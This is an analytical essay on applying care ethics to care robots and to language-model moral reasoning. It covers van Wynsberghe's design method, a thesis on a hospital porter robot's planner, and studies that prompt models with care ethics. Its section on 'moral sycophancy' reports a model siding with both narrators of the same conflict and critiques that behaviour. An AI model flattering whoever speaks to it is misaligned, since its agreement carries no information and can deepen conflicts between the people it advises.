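3. They describe the robot's capabilities and appearance. If no robot exists yet, they can use the first two steps to decide what it should be like.
4. They describe the same practice again with the robot in it.
5. They compare the two descriptions.
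6. They recommend changes to the design, to how people use the robot, or to policy.

In the first two steps, designers do much of the noticing that a module given a finished description cannot do. But they mostly notice things about a ward and its routines, and the woman who will be living there when the robot arrives may not have moved in yet.

The method applies only to care practices, for which van Wynsberghe sets two conditions. The practice must respond to a need, and the carer and the cared-for must both take part intentionally. A robot that serves beer fails the first condition because people can be well without beer. A milking robot meets both, since the cow has swollen udders and walks to the machine to be milked. The second condition is awkward for a method designed for hospitals, because infants and people in a coma cannot take part intentionally in her sense, although she insists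 that they deserve care.

### Three ways to lift a patient

Van Wynsberghe's slides *Understanding the complexity of care in context* apply the method to lifting a patient in a nursing home. The nurse currently operates a mechanical lift by remote control. The lift raises the patient quite high and the nurse watches the control, so they neither touch nor make eye contact. The slides compare this with two robots. RI-MAN, from the Japanese research institute Riken, lifts people autonomously. HAL, made by Cyberdyne, is an exoskeleton the nurse wears to take some of the weight.

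| Element | Mechanical lift | RI-MAN | HAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | nurse may attend to the control instead of the patient | robot | nurse and patient |
| Responsibility | nurse and lift | robot | nurse and robot |
| Competence | lift handles angle and speed, but not the social side | robot | nurse and robot |
| Responsiveness | nurse judges whether the patient has been lifted | robot | nurse and patient |

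Van Wynsberghe prefers HAL for hospitals and nursing homes because it keeps the nurse and patient in contact. She thinks patients come to trust their carers during routine tasks such as bathing, and that this trust later makes them more honest about their symptoms and more willing to take their medication. With RI-MAN, patients would learn to trust the robot instead. She suggests that RI-MAN may be more suitable in a private home.

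This argument is plausible, but the slides give no measurements of trust. Some patients may find it humiliating to be carried by a nurse they know and prefer the machine. The method allows for this because designers are supposed to find out how people experience the practice, but the preference for HAL applies to everyone in the building.

She also used the method to devise a robot that, unlike HAL and RI-MAN, did not already exist. *A method for integrating ethics into the design of robots* (van Wynsberghe, 2013) proposes the "wee-bot", which would collect and test urine samples from children with cancer.

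### Whether the four elements are enough

Designers who start from Tronto's four elements may miss things caregivers worry about. For *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 298 caregivers in the United States, Mexico and Chile. Each caregiver evaluated four kinds of robot, designed to deliver supplies, help patients into bed, monitor vital signs or assist with mobility.

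Caregivers in all three countries were generally positive about robots, particularly for logistics and heavy physical work, but less keen on them for tasks that involve a lot of personal interaction. They hoped for a lighter workload, lower risk and more autonomy for patients, and worried about dependability, human oversight and losing jobs to robots. Caregivers in different countries shared many of these concerns but interpreted and ranked them differently.

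Dependability fits under competence, and oversight fits under responsibility. Job losses are harder to place because the four elements concern how well someone gives care, not what happens to the person who used to give it. *Emotional Labor and the Problem of Exploitation in Roboticized Care Practices* similarly criticizes van Wynsberghe's method for neglecting the exploitation of care workers, though it calls the method arguably the most developed use of care ethics to assess assistive robots.

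Londoño and colleagues thought that care ethics alone would not cover everything participants might raise, so they added consequentialism and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's capability approach to their analysis. The capability approach asks whether people are able to have the things a dignified life requires, such as health and control over their surroundings. The researchers chose these theories while designing the framework for the analysis, so the choice is not evidence about what caregivers value.

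The survey and van Wynsberghe's method could also lead designers to different robots. Caregivers most welcomed robots for hard physical work. Helping someone into bed is such work, so a designer with only the survey might well automate it. Van Wynsberghe would first ask what else happens between the nurse and the patient during the lift. Neither source shows what patients want, since the survey covered only caregivers.

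### A porter robot in the corridor

For years, people cited van Wynsberghe's method more than they used it. *From care practices to speculative vignettes* (2024) reported that no known empirical study had followed it. Nicolas Landuyt then tried it in his master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *From Moral Will to Moral Skill* (2026). He worked as an intern at Heemskerk Innovative Technology, a small Dutch robotics company with a background in nuclear technology and remotely operated machines.

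The robot was a PAL Tiago, which has arms and a wheeled base that can move in any direction. Its job was to carry goods or waste between wards, along corridors it shared with patients, visitors and staff. Landuyt programmed only how it moved among people, and he treated good movement as a form of care at a distance. This stretches van Wynsberghe's conditions, because although the ward needs its supplies, a patient walking down the corridor has not asked the robot for anything and mostly needs it to keep out of her way. Treating movement as care also makes the problem easier, because the robot does not have to work out what anyone needs beyond space and safety.

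Landuyt first assumed that engineers neglect care because their will to act ethically is too weak. After his interviews, he concluded that the engineers had the moral will but lacked the moral skill, by which he mainly means tools for turning values into specifications. One engineer told him that the goal was to build something patients actually needed, but that it was hard to account for their experience during development because nobody could measure it. The team could easily measure how many kilograms the robot lifted.

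The engineers also noticed that van Wynsberghe's steps go from describing a robot to evaluating it, with no guidance on how to build it. One said the method offered limited guidance for small, everyday development choices. This is a fair criticism, although Landuyt presents the method as more linear than it is, since van Wynsberghe expects teams to repeat steps with each new prototype. Landuyt rearranged the six steps into a cycle of three phases, in which a team explores the practice, develops the robot and then evaluates it in use.

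### What nurses and engineers meant

Landuyt reports interviews with 19 people for the first phase, conducted in different ways. He interviewed four engineers for 45 to 60 minutes each. On the care side, he relied partly on interviews that a partner project was running with its own questions, and he asked nurses and movement therapists further questions when the robot was brought in. He found that the two groups used the same words differently.

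| Value | Nurses | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | reading a patient's body and unspoken signals | detecting something with a sensor |
| Responsiveness | the patient feels heard | the system gives a signal, such as a light or a click |
| Competence | patients trust the robot and go along with it | the robot completes its task |
| Responsibility | the robot takes work off the staff | someone is accountable if it fails |

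One engineer described attentiveness as a trigger, where a sensor detects that a patient has left the bed and the system sends an alarm. A care worker described good contact with a robot as a feeling that it moves with you. As an example of responsiveness, a nurse mentioned patients who start talking back, while an engineer mentioned pressing a button and hearing a click.

The evidence for this table is mostly short fragments of what people said, and Landuyt does not claim that it holds for nurses and engineers in general. An engineer who is asked how a robot could be attentive will probably talk about sensors, because a robot can only notice things through sensors. The same engineer may understand what attentiveness means in a nurse. Still, the difference matters in a design meeting, because everyone may agree that the robot should be responsive when the nurses expect it to adapt to patients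 and the engineers plan to add a light.

### From three values to requirements

To prevent this, Landuyt used a hierarchy from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, in which a designer translates each value into a norm and each norm into a design requirement. He chose three values that came up often and that the two groups disagreed about most. The third, justice, is not one of Tronto's elements.

| Value | Norm | Requirement |
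|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | people can tell from the robot's movement where it is going | a planner that makes its intention visible, for example by turning before it moves off |
| Attentiveness | people take priority over objects | costs that depend on how close a person is |
| Justice | no single standard for every place | settings that can differ between a hospital and a care home |

An engineer can build all three, but the first two lose most of the original value. Legible movement gives information to the patient, whereas responsiveness in Tronto's sense depends on information from the patient. A robot can signal every turn clearly without detecting how anyone reacts. A penalty based on distance makes the robot avoid a man leaning on the handrail to catch his breath exactly as it would avoid a visitor checking her phone in the same spot, without detecting that the man needs help.

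The legibility requirement did change the robot. The Tiago can slide sideways without turning, which is efficient but made its movements hard for people to predict. Landuyt therefore programmed it to turn before moving in a new direction and limited its speed to 0.4 metres per second. These changes restricted the robot's movement so that people could understand it better, and they did not require a theory of care.

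The simulator posed a problem for attentiveness because the simulated robot's laser scanner could not detect the human figures shown on the screen. Landuyt sees this as a bias in tools made for a world of static objects. He wrote a program that reads each figure's position from the simulator and passes it to the planner. This was a sensible repair, but it meant that the planner received the exact positions of the people it was tracking, by default only two, and never had to detect anyone.

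### The weights in the code

To steer the robot, Landuyt used a method called social momentum, developed by the roboticist Christoforos Mavrogiannis and colleagues. The robot tries to keep to one side of an approaching person so that the person can tell early which way it will pass. Every 0.05 seconds, the planner generates 250 possible paths for the next three seconds and scores each with a cost function:

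*J* = *w*₁*C*(goal) + *w*₂*C*(obstacles) + *w*₃*C*(momentum)

The robot gives priority to paths with a low total. This is the same additive model, applied to paths instead of moral choices, and it has all the limits of fixed weights.

The momentum term depends on a quantity *ℓ*, which the planner calculates from the positions and velocities of the robot and the person. The sign of *ℓ* shows which side they are passing on. Each time step in which *ℓ* keeps its sign lowers the path's cost by 11.0 × |*ℓ*|. If the sign flips because the robot changes sides, the cost rises by 10. The cost for the remaining progress to the goal has a weight of 2.0.

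Landuyt found these numbers written directly into code he had inherited. The robot had no setting for them, so changing them required editing the code. He divided 11 by 2 and concluded that the robot gave politeness 5.5 times as much weight as efficiency.

That conclusion holds only if *ℓ* and the goal cost are on the same scale and the planner adds them up in the same way. *ℓ* is a position multiplied by a velocity, but the thesis does not define the goal cost, and the definition makes a large difference. At 0.4 metres per second, the robot can get at most 1.2 metres closer to its goal in three seconds. The table shows how much the robot could lower the goal cost by heading straight there instead of standing still, under three possible definitions. For comparison, changing sides adds a cost of at least 10.

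| Goal cost | Most that progress can save | Would the robot change sides to save time? |
|---|---|---|
| metres left at the end of the path | 2 × 1.2 = 2.4 | never |
| metres left, added up over 15 steps | 2 × 9.6 = 19.2 | sometimes |
| centimetres left at the end of the path | 2 × 120 = 240 | often |

With the same weights of 11 and 2, politeness could have absolute priority over efficiency or very little.

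*ℓ* also varies from person to person. It grows with speed, so the robot gets a larger reward for passing a hurrying nurse consistently than for passing a slow patient at the same distance. A carer would probably want the opposite, because the patient is less able to jump aside.

Landuyt's broader point is that somebody chose how the robot would trade clear movement against speed, and a care robot project inherited that choice without anyone there discussing it. This point does not depend on the figure of 5.5. He recommends that teams check inherited code for such constants before they write their own. They would also have to find out what each term measures, since they cannot predict what the robot will do from the weights alone.

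### The same movement in a hospital and a care home

Landuyt then evaluated the result with 20 people, including nurses, managers and engineers. They watched pairs of videos of three simulated scenes: a busy hallway, a narrow passage with a wheelchair user, and an emergency in which a nurse rushes towards the robot. In each pair, the robot used social momentum in one video and Nav2, a standard navigation program that tends to keep to its path and react late, in the other.

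According to Landuyt, hospital staff thought Nav2 was predictable and safe, and often found social momentum erratic. People in the care home saw Nav2 as rude because it stopped and waited, which struck them as a lack of reciprocity, while social momentum seemed attentive because it moved aside. Landuyt concludes that no single way of moving can be good care everywhere.

His appendix lists each person's choices, and they support this much less clearly. It has entries for 16 people instead of 20. This is how many of them preferred Nav2:

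| Scene | Care home (7 people) | Hospital (6 people) | Clinic or disability care (3 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy hallway | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Narrow passage | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Emergency | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Most people from the care home preferred Nav2 in both everyday scenes, like the hospital staff. The largest difference was in the busy hallway, where three of the seven people from the care home chose social momentum, compared with one of the six from the hospital. If the setting made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur more than half the time. The two groups may have differed more in their comments than in their choices, but Landuyt mostly summarises the comments.

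The choices differ much more between scenes. In the everyday scenes, 26 of the 32 choices were for Nav2, while in the emergency 14 of the 16 people chose social momentum. This supports the idea that the same way of moving can be right in one situation and wrong in another, but urgency seems to have mattered more than the building.

The comparison was also uneven, as Landuyt acknowledges. Nav2 had a map of the building, whereas social momentum had none and had trouble with walls, so people may have disliked that more than the way it moved around others. The simulated people followed fixed routes and never reacted to the robot. The simulation therefore couldn't show the robot and a person making way for each other, which is the closest thing in a corridor to the reciprocity van Wynsberghe requires.

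The engineering measures did not predict people's preferences either. In the hallway scenes, social momentum moved far more smoothly than Nav2, with a typical jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of 3 to 4 m/s³ compared with 12 to 14, yet most people preferred Nav2. Social momentum, though meant to be polite, also often came within 45 centimetres of people, a distance that Landuyt classes as intimate.

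Only one of the 16 people was a patient. That patient preferred Nav2 in the busy hallway and social momentum in the other two scenes, and was the only person from the care home to choose social momentum in the narrow passage. One patient's choices don't show what other patients would prefer. But care ethicists think that whether care is good depends partly on how the person cared for receives it, and nearly all the judgements about rudeness came from staff.

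Landuyt turned his findings into separate guidelines for hospitals and care homes. He tells designers to keep a small margin around obstacles in hospitals and a large one in care homes, but a page later he recommends the reverse. For hospitals, he also recommends an average speed above 0.8 metres per second, twice the limit he set for his own planner.

In his master's thesis, Landuyt applied care ethics from workplace observation through to a working planner, and he uncovered choices in the software that the engineers had not made deliberately. The thesis shows that this can be done, but not that the method produces better robots, because he had no comparison with a team that worked without it. If anything, the planner he chose for the sake of care performed worse than the standard one in ordinary conditions. The evidence that engineers found the method useful is also weak. They were mostly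 silent when he presented the ethical requirements as text and began to argue about them once he drew the process as a cycle, but he was observing colleagues respond to his own work.

### Values that change while the robot runs

If good care differs from place to place, designers could let the people in each place adjust the robot. Landuyt suggests a slider that care staff could move between urgency and comfort, and robots that switch automatically between a hospital mode and a care home mode. He built neither, but he made some settings adjustable at startup, which cut the time needed to try a new value from about four minutes to a few seconds.

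In *Overcoming Carer Shortages with Care Robots* (2019), Adam Poulsen and Oliver Burmeister propose that a care robot should make some trade-offs between values itself, at run time, to suit the person it is looking after. Designers would still decide beforehand which values the robot must never give up. Poulsen and Burmeister offer this as a design approach and did not deploy a robot in a care home.

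A toy example can show how this might work. Suppose a device gives a weight of *λ* to leaving a woman in peace and 1 − *λ* to her health. A second reminder about a tablet disturbs her by 1 and benefits her health by *h*, so the device reminds her again if

(1 − *λ*)*h* > *λ*.

For a vitamin with *h* = 1, the device repeats itself only while *λ* is below 0.5. Suppose *λ* starts at 0.4 and rises by 0.05 each time she waves the device away. After two such evenings, *λ* reaches 0.5 and the device stops repeating itself about vitamins. For insulin, with *h* = 5, it would stop only if *λ* reached about 0.83. If the designers cap *λ* at 0.8, her refusals can stop the device from repeating itself about vitamins but not about insulin.

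This is more responsive than a number left in the code years ago. But the designers still have to choose the limit of 0.8, and that choice determines how far a woman may refuse help with her own health. The device also treats her waving it away as a sign that she values her peace, when she may not have heard what it said.

The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn makes a similar proposal in *Artificial systems with moral capacities?* (2020), but takes her ethical framework from Nussbaum's capability approach. Her system would support older people at home and would have to decide, for instance, how insistently to remind someone to take medication and when to alert the family. People weigh their independence, their health and their relatives' worries differently, so the system would learn each user's values by interacting with them. Misselhorn presents a research plan rather than a finished system.

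A care ethicist might like this system better than the theory behind it because, unlike the Tiago in the corridor, it attends to one particular person and lets her correct it. The capability approach also gives her a claim to health and independence that does not depend on anyone being close to her, which helps people who have no visitors. However, the system learns how she generally ranks her values, and she may need something different on a particular night. Van Wynsberghe quotes Tronto's warning that an institution is likely to do harm if it presumes that needs are fixed. For example, a woman who used to want to be left alone may, after a fall, want someone to check on her every hour.

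## Care ethics as an instruction to a language model

Landuyt had to turn attentiveness into a penalty for passing too close to people before his robot could use it. A designer who works with a language model can instead describe care ethics to the model in words. Since 2025, several systems that compare or combine ethical theories have included care ethics this way.

### A theory in a sentence

A module of this kind is a short text, *t*ᵢ, that the designer puts in front of the description of a case, *S*. The model writes some reasoning and ends with a verdict in a fixed form, such as "Support" or "Oppose", which a program can read. In symbols,

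*y*ᵢ ~ *P*(*y* | *S*, *t*ᵢ),

where *y*ᵢ is the answer under theory *i*, drawn from the model's probabilities for all the answers it could give. To turn a utilitarian module into a care ethics module, the designer changes *t*ᵢ and leaves everything else alone.

The prompt text for care ethics can be very short. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) inserts only the theory's name into a sentence telling the model that it is a scholar specialising in that theory. *MET* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), a system for moral reasoning in six languages, uses two sentences that tell the model to focus on relationships, dependency and responsibility, and to "consider how care, empathy, and responsiveness should guide the decision".

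That is a fair summary of care ethics for its length, although responsiveness, in Tronto's sense, mostly comes after the decision. The brevity may not matter much, because a language model's training data probably includes a good deal about care ethics, and the name alone can lead the model to use some of it. But the modules all run on the same model. If it misreads a situation when answering as a utilitarian, it will probably make the same mistake when answering as a care ethicist.

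In some systems, care ethics is one label among several. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) has a model invent six personas for each health question, each with a name, a core value, an ethical framework, a right or duty, an emotion and a role. One example is a utilitarian "Public Health Steward", and another persona could be a care ethicist. When a model summarised what the personas had said, its answer covered 44% of the relevant values, compared with 32% without personas. With ChatGPT, the share fell from 27% without personas to 21% with them. These percentages measure only the share of relevant values that the combined answer covers, so a persona could argue in ways that don't fit its label without changing them.

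### Care ethics joined to Schwartz's values

The result most favourable to care ethics comes from Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025), in *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*. They tested 12 open models, with between 3 and 123 billion parameters, on four datasets of moral questions. Their care ethics prompt also uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic values, which includes benevolence, security, tradition and power. It works in three steps:

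1. The model imagines that it is the main person in the scenario and believes in Schwartz's values. It reasons from them and picks a label.
2. It then imagines that it believes in care ethics, which the prompt describes in one sentence about empathy, relationships and "contextual responsibility".
3. It checks whether this new analysis agrees with the label it has already picked, and keeps or changes the label.

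Chakraborty and her co-authors chose this combination after trying four value systems with each of eight ethical theories on two of the models. Schwartz's values with care ethics had the highest average accuracy, at 62.73%. Moral foundations theory, another psychological account of values, reached 62.33% with deontology. The 0.4-point gap is too small to show that care ethics is the better guide.

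The table shows the average accuracy of all 12 models, calculated from the scores that Chakraborty and colleagues report for each one.

| Dataset | Label only | Free reasoning, then label | Schwartz and care ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value Kaleidoscope | 68.5 | 72.4 | 73.0 |
| UniMoral | 63.8 | 65.7 | 67.0 |
| MoralCoT | 58.3 | 61.6 | 63.1 |
| ETHICS (Deontology) | 59.1 | 63.5 | 61.4 |

In the study's regression, which controls for differences between models and datasets, free reasoning scored 3.6 points higher than giving only a label, and Schwartz with care ethics scored 3.7 points higher. Nearly all the benefit of the care ethics prompt therefore seems to come from having the model reason at all. A third prompt, which tells the model to reason from first principles, gained 7.3 points, but this result is hard to interpret because the prompt printed in the appendix includes a slot for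 the correct label. The appendix may reproduce the wrong version, since models given the correct label should have scored far higher.

Chakraborty and colleagues never tested care ethics alone. They thought a theory without a value system would be too rigid to guide a model, and a value system without a theory too abstract. This is a reasonable way to design a prompt, but it means we can't tell how much of the 3.7 points is due to care ethics. Schwartz's list includes benevolence, which the prompt explains as kindness and goodwill towards others, so the prompt has the model consider something close to care before the theory.

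The fourth dataset scores answers by whether they match duty-based judgements. Here, 8 of the 12 models did worse with Schwartz and care ethics than with free reasoning. Qwen 2.5 (14B) fell from 72.9% to 65.0%, while LLaMA-3.3 (70B) rose from 68.8% to 75.9%. The losses need not count against care ethics, because a care module whose answers always matched deontology's would add nothing to a multi-theory reasoner. The gains elsewhere likewise give care ethics little support, because accuracy on these datasets measures agreement with labels from people who were not judging as care ethicists. In Value Kaleidoscope, GPT-4 wrote the labels and people checked them. Many of the questions also have little to do with care, such as whether the value "well-being" supports or opposes removing a tumour.

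UniMoral comes closest to asking about a particular person, because each annotator adds a line or two of self-description. In one example, the annotator manages a bakery and likes to see the staff well looked after, and the dilemma is whether a scientist should publish a cure at once or first find a company to produce it. The model's sample answer under Schwartz and care ethics says that a bakery manager prizes reliability and then that a utilitarian would favour waiting, but it does not mention care ethics.

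Chakraborty and colleagues print six sample answers for this prompt. In five of them, the part reserved for care ethics argues instead from deontology, utilitarianism, consequentialism or ethical pluralism. Only one, about a man with evidence that a company is poisoning a community, argues from care ethics. If the samples are typical, the models were often not following the theory that the scores are supposed to measure.

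The study also trained a small model on reasoning written by two large ones. The large models received each scenario with its correct label and had to explain the label through Schwartz's values and care ethics. This shows that a model can write a care ethics justification for someone else's verdict, so a fluent justification is weak evidence that care ethics played any part in reaching the verdict.

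### Choosing from 37 grounds

Lee and her co-authors let the model decide whether care ethics is relevant. One co-author, Peter Railton, the philosopher who wrote about Juan and Linda, helped compile a list of 37 "grounds" for moral reasoning. Eight are ethical theories, including care ethics. The others include sources of moral authority, value systems, and ways to handle conflict or uncertainty. The researchers first give the model the case and the whole list, and it picks the grounds that suit the case. They then give it the case again, with an instruction to follow those grounds in its reasoning.

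The test used 1,852 long scenarios in English, Spanish, Chinese, Korean, Hindi and Malay. Each scenario comes with descriptions of characters who hold different values, and the model has to say whether a character would find an action acceptable, answering yes, no or ambiguous. Since the description states what the character values, the researchers can check the answer without settling who is right about ethics. The model has to take somebody else's point of view, which is part of attentiveness, but it does not have to discover what that point of view is.

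The prompts alone helped little. Averaged over this and two other datasets, the score rose by 0.81 points for one small model and fell by 0.46 and 3.46 for two others. The researchers then trained each model on its own reasoning, using only the cases where it had reached the right answer. With this training, all three models improved, by 4.23, 3.02 and 0.63 points.

In their discussion of these results, Lee and colleagues do not say how often the models chose care ethics or how much it helped. They had a good way to measure how much each ground helped, which was to compare scores with and without it in the prompt, using only the cases in which the model had picked it. The gains they single out belong to other grounds, such as first-principles reasoning in English (9.0 points) and "relation-based authority" in Spanish (11.8 points). They connect the Spanish result to the closeness of Latin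 American families. But despite its name, relation-based authority has little to do with care, since the model is instructed to appeal to shared commitments and collective endorsement.

The study includes two lists of ten grounds that the model chose, and neither includes care ethics. One list is for a doctor who wonders whether to tell patients which political candidate would be best for their health care. The model picked rights, contractarianism and virtue ethics, among others. A care ethicist would surely have expected care ethics to be on that list, since the case concerns a doctor's relationship with his patients.

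The other list concerns a fire chief who let off-duty firefighters take wood from trees they had felled. The character cares about ethical conduct in public service but also believes in forgiving honest mistakes, so the right answer to whether punishing the chief is acceptable is "ambiguous". The model answered yes. Its reasoning mentioned only two of its ten grounds, both about upholding standards, and left out the character's belief in forgiveness.

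A care module in this design therefore has an effect only if the model first chooses it and then uses it. The choice is unstable. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, two runs of the same model agreed at 0.47 and different models at 0.26. In a sample of 20 English cases, the model used 52% of the chosen grounds in its reasoning before training and 61% after. Even a ground that is used may get only a sentence. In the doctor's case, the trained model considered eight grounds but gave most of them a one-line verdict and never weighed them against each other.

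Selecting the grounds does have some merit. The trained model scored 57.9 in Korean, Hindi and Malay when a model chose the grounds, and 55.9 when they were chosen at random. A case about tax law may not need care ethics, and Collins said that care ethics was never meant to cover all of morality.

### Dilemmas with no way out

De Kuthy Meurers and his colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to know whether a model that learns to argue better also judges better. They took dilemmas from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*, and had a small model, Gemma-4 4B, argue each one under five theories: Kantian ethics, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics and social contract theory. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt and judged them in pairs, and training rewarded the answers that won.

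The researchers worried that the model would earn easy rewards by proposing compromises, so they removed dilemmas that allowed one. A larger model translated each story into logic, as a premise *P* and two duties, *D*₁ and *D*₂. A logic solver then checked three conditions:

- *P* and *D*₁ can be true together.
- *P* and *D*₂ can be true together.
- *P*, *D*₁ and *D*₂ cannot all be true together.

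Of 185 candidate dilemmas, 156 passed. The Heinz dilemma illustrates the effect on care ethics. If *s* means that Heinz steals the drug, the duty to save his wife is *s* and the duty to respect property is not-*s*. No action satisfies both, so the dilemma passes. Amy was looking for a different kind of answer, such as *l*, that the druggist lets him pay later. If *l* is added, the duty to his wife becomes "*s* or *l*", and Heinz can meet both duties when *l* is true and *s* is false. The dilemma then fails the third condition, so the model never trains on it.

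The sample dilemma in the researchers' instructions is similar. A man steals bread for his sister's starving child, and it is given as a fact that he has no legal way to get food. A care ethicist would want to know who had established that. In a separate batch of 130 invented dilemmas, 20 failed because both duties could be met. The researchers say that most of the failures are not genuine dilemmas. By their definition that is correct, but a carer spends much of her time trying to turn genuine dilemmas into cases where both duties can be met.

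The solver checks only the translation, as De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues acknowledge, so the story itself may still contain a way out. The model could suggest one, but it receives the case with two competing values already named and an instruction to resolve the tension between them.

Training changed the model's style in much the same way under every theory. The researchers measured 101 features of the answers, such as sentence length and the use of "because", and compared the model's first and second attempts at each dilemma. Differences between features accounted for 85% of the variance in how much they changed, and the assigned theory explained at most 15%. Most features (86%) moved in the same direction under all five theories, and only two reliably reversed, both under Kantian ethics.

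The answers became more categorical after training. "Must" and "should" became more frequent under every theory, with the largest increase under care ethics, at 49%, compared with 24% under Kantian ethics. One might have expected the opposite, since care ethics is the theory that most distrusts general rules. Care ethics answers may have started with fewer of these words, which would make the same absolute increase a larger percentage, but training clearly did not make them more tentative.

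These figures measure changes in style. They show that the reward favoured one way of arguing whatever the theory, but not that the theories led to the same verdicts or that their arguments were 85% alike. The judge's criteria included cogency, clarity, emotional appeal and whether the argument helped to resolve the issue. None covered whether the answer had considered what a person in the story needed, or what one would have to ask to find out.

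### Siding with whoever is speaking

After training, the researchers tested the model on material it had not seen. In one test, it gave advice on 1,391 posts about everyday conflicts, reading each post once in its original form and once retold from the other side. The researchers counted it as moral sycophancy if the model sided with the narrator both times. They also tested the untrained model with four worked examples in the prompt, chosen to discourage such behaviour.

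| Measure (%) | Before training | After training | Untrained, with four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sides with both narrators | 45.3 | 44.0 | 26.8 |
| Accepts the narrator's framing | 5.2 | 7.5 | 29.0 |
| Gives indirect advice | 25.5 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| Changes its verdict when the options swap places | 14.3 | 6.6 | 2.1 |

The last row comes from a different test, on ambiguous moral choices. Training made the model more direct and more consistent, but hardly less likely to agree with whoever was talking to it. The models scored their own replies for framing and indirectness. A larger model rescored the replies and found much more acceptance of the narrator's framing than the self-scores had, at 54.3% before training and 58.6% after. Both sets of scores changed in the same direction, and De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues rely only on that direction. On a set of fables with known morals, accuracy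 fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

These results should worry anyone who wants a responsive machine. Suppose the woman's daughter writes that her mother snaps at her whenever she points out a mistake in the pill box, and the model tells the daughter that she is only trying to help. The mother then writes that her daughter treats her like a patient, and the model tells the mother that she deserves more respect. Both find the model understanding, and each has less reason to listen to the other. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues cite evidence that a single sycophantic exchange makes people less willing to repair a conflict. This is a serious failure under care ethics, in which preserving relationships matters.

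Siding with both narrators is also a failure of attention. If the model would agree with the daughter whether or not she was being overbearing, its agreement contains no information about her situation. Similarly, a smile at praise gave the estimate-act-observe loop almost no information about her mother's need.

The tests did not compare theories, so they don't show whether a care ethics instruction makes sycophancy better or worse. An instruction to show empathy might make a model side even more readily with the user, while an instruction to think about relationships might make it consider the other person in the story. The four examples reduced sycophancy but greatly increased acceptance of the narrator's framing, which suggests that prompts can make a large difference, though not always a welcome one. Someone could easily run the same test with the two sentences from *MET* in the prompt.

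### Whether the instruction changes the verdict

None of the three studies reports how often a care ethics prompt leads to a different verdict from another theory's prompt on the same cases, and none had care ethicists rate the answers. Without this information, a designer cannot tell whether a care module adds a distinct perspective or only rewords the model's usual answers.

The accuracy scores show that the longer prompt, which included Schwartz's values and care ethics, changed some of Qwen 2.5 (14B)'s verdicts, though Schwartz's values may be as responsible for this as care ethics. On the duty-based dataset, the model scored 7.9 points lower with this prompt than with free reasoning. Since an unchanged verdict keeps its score, at least 7.9% of the verdicts changed, or about 280 out of 3,536. The true number could be much larger, because verdicts that became correct would offset others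 that became incorrect.

Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, offer clearer evidence that a prompted theory can change an outcome. In their system, language models debate a question and another model judges each exchange. The judge gives each side a score for logic and a score for ethics, and combines them with weights:

*σ* = *w*(logic) × *σ*(logic) + *w*(ethics) × *σ*(ethics).

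A side wins the exchange if its total exceeds the other's by a set margin. In one experiment, an empiricist and a believer in the supernatural debated whether free will exists, ten times under each setting. The empiricist came out ahead when the judge considered only logic, or logic and deontology together, but the believer did when it considered only deontology, although the arguments were similar. This compares logic with an ethical theory, on a question that is not mainly about ethics. Giovannelli and Kent used only one of the system's six ethical settings, deontology, so the experiment is no evidence that care ethics and deontology would reach different verdicts.

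A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers would give one model the same cases with a care ethics prompt, a prompt for each rival theory, and a prompt with no theory, and run each version twice. The second run would show how often the model contradicts itself because it picks its words partly at random. If 12% of verdicts differ between the care ethics prompt and the prompt with no theory, but 9% differ between two runs with no theory, the instruction accounts for only about 3 percentage points. People who work on care ethics could then rate the reasoning without knowing which prompt produced it. *MoReBench* already has expert criteria for five other theories.

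The choice of cases would also matter. In the Georgia Tech surveys, ethicists answering for different theories mostly agreed. A care module could therefore apply its theory correctly and still seldom change a verdict, so the test should also count the questions and new options the module produces.

### What the model does with a person

A designer can tell a language model about circumstances that the earlier systems had no way to represent, such as the woman's stroke, or that her late husband's praise made her hate being praised for small things. Nobody has to turn these circumstances into features, give them weights or work out how they interact with her mood. The model can also propose an action that is not on a list, such as letting her find the misplaced pill herself, provided that the designer does not force it to choose a label. This is an advance over weighted duties and a library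 of four cases, and it does not depend on finding a principle of care.

But the advance comes mainly from the model's ability to use language, and a utilitarian prompt would benefit from it just as much. The care ethics instruction adds guidance about what to pay attention to, though it may add only vocabulary. By their own scoring, the models in the DeepMind study gave validation in about 98% of their replies to the advice posts, both before and after training. Because almost everyone received validation, it doesn't reflect anything particular to the person receiving it.

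One way to test whether a model attends to a particular person or only uses the language of care is to change the person and keep everything else the same. Suppose the model advises two helpers, one sitting with the woman who hates praise and the other with a woman who has lost confidence and longs to hear that she is doing well. If it tells both helpers to acknowledge her feelings and preserve her dignity, it has used the language of care but none of the information it had about either woman. If it tells the first helper to say nothing and the second to point out the 27 pills in the right place, it has done at least part of what Noddings and Tronto ask of a carer.

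Even then, somebody had to tell the model about the husband. Under the instruction in *MET*, the model considers how care should guide the decision, but it can do this without asking the woman a single question. A designer could easily add a sentence telling the model to ask first and to change its advice if her answer is unexpected. To find out whether that worked, the designer would have to let the model talk to people over several turns. Chakraborty and colleagues say they tested theirs on single, static questions.
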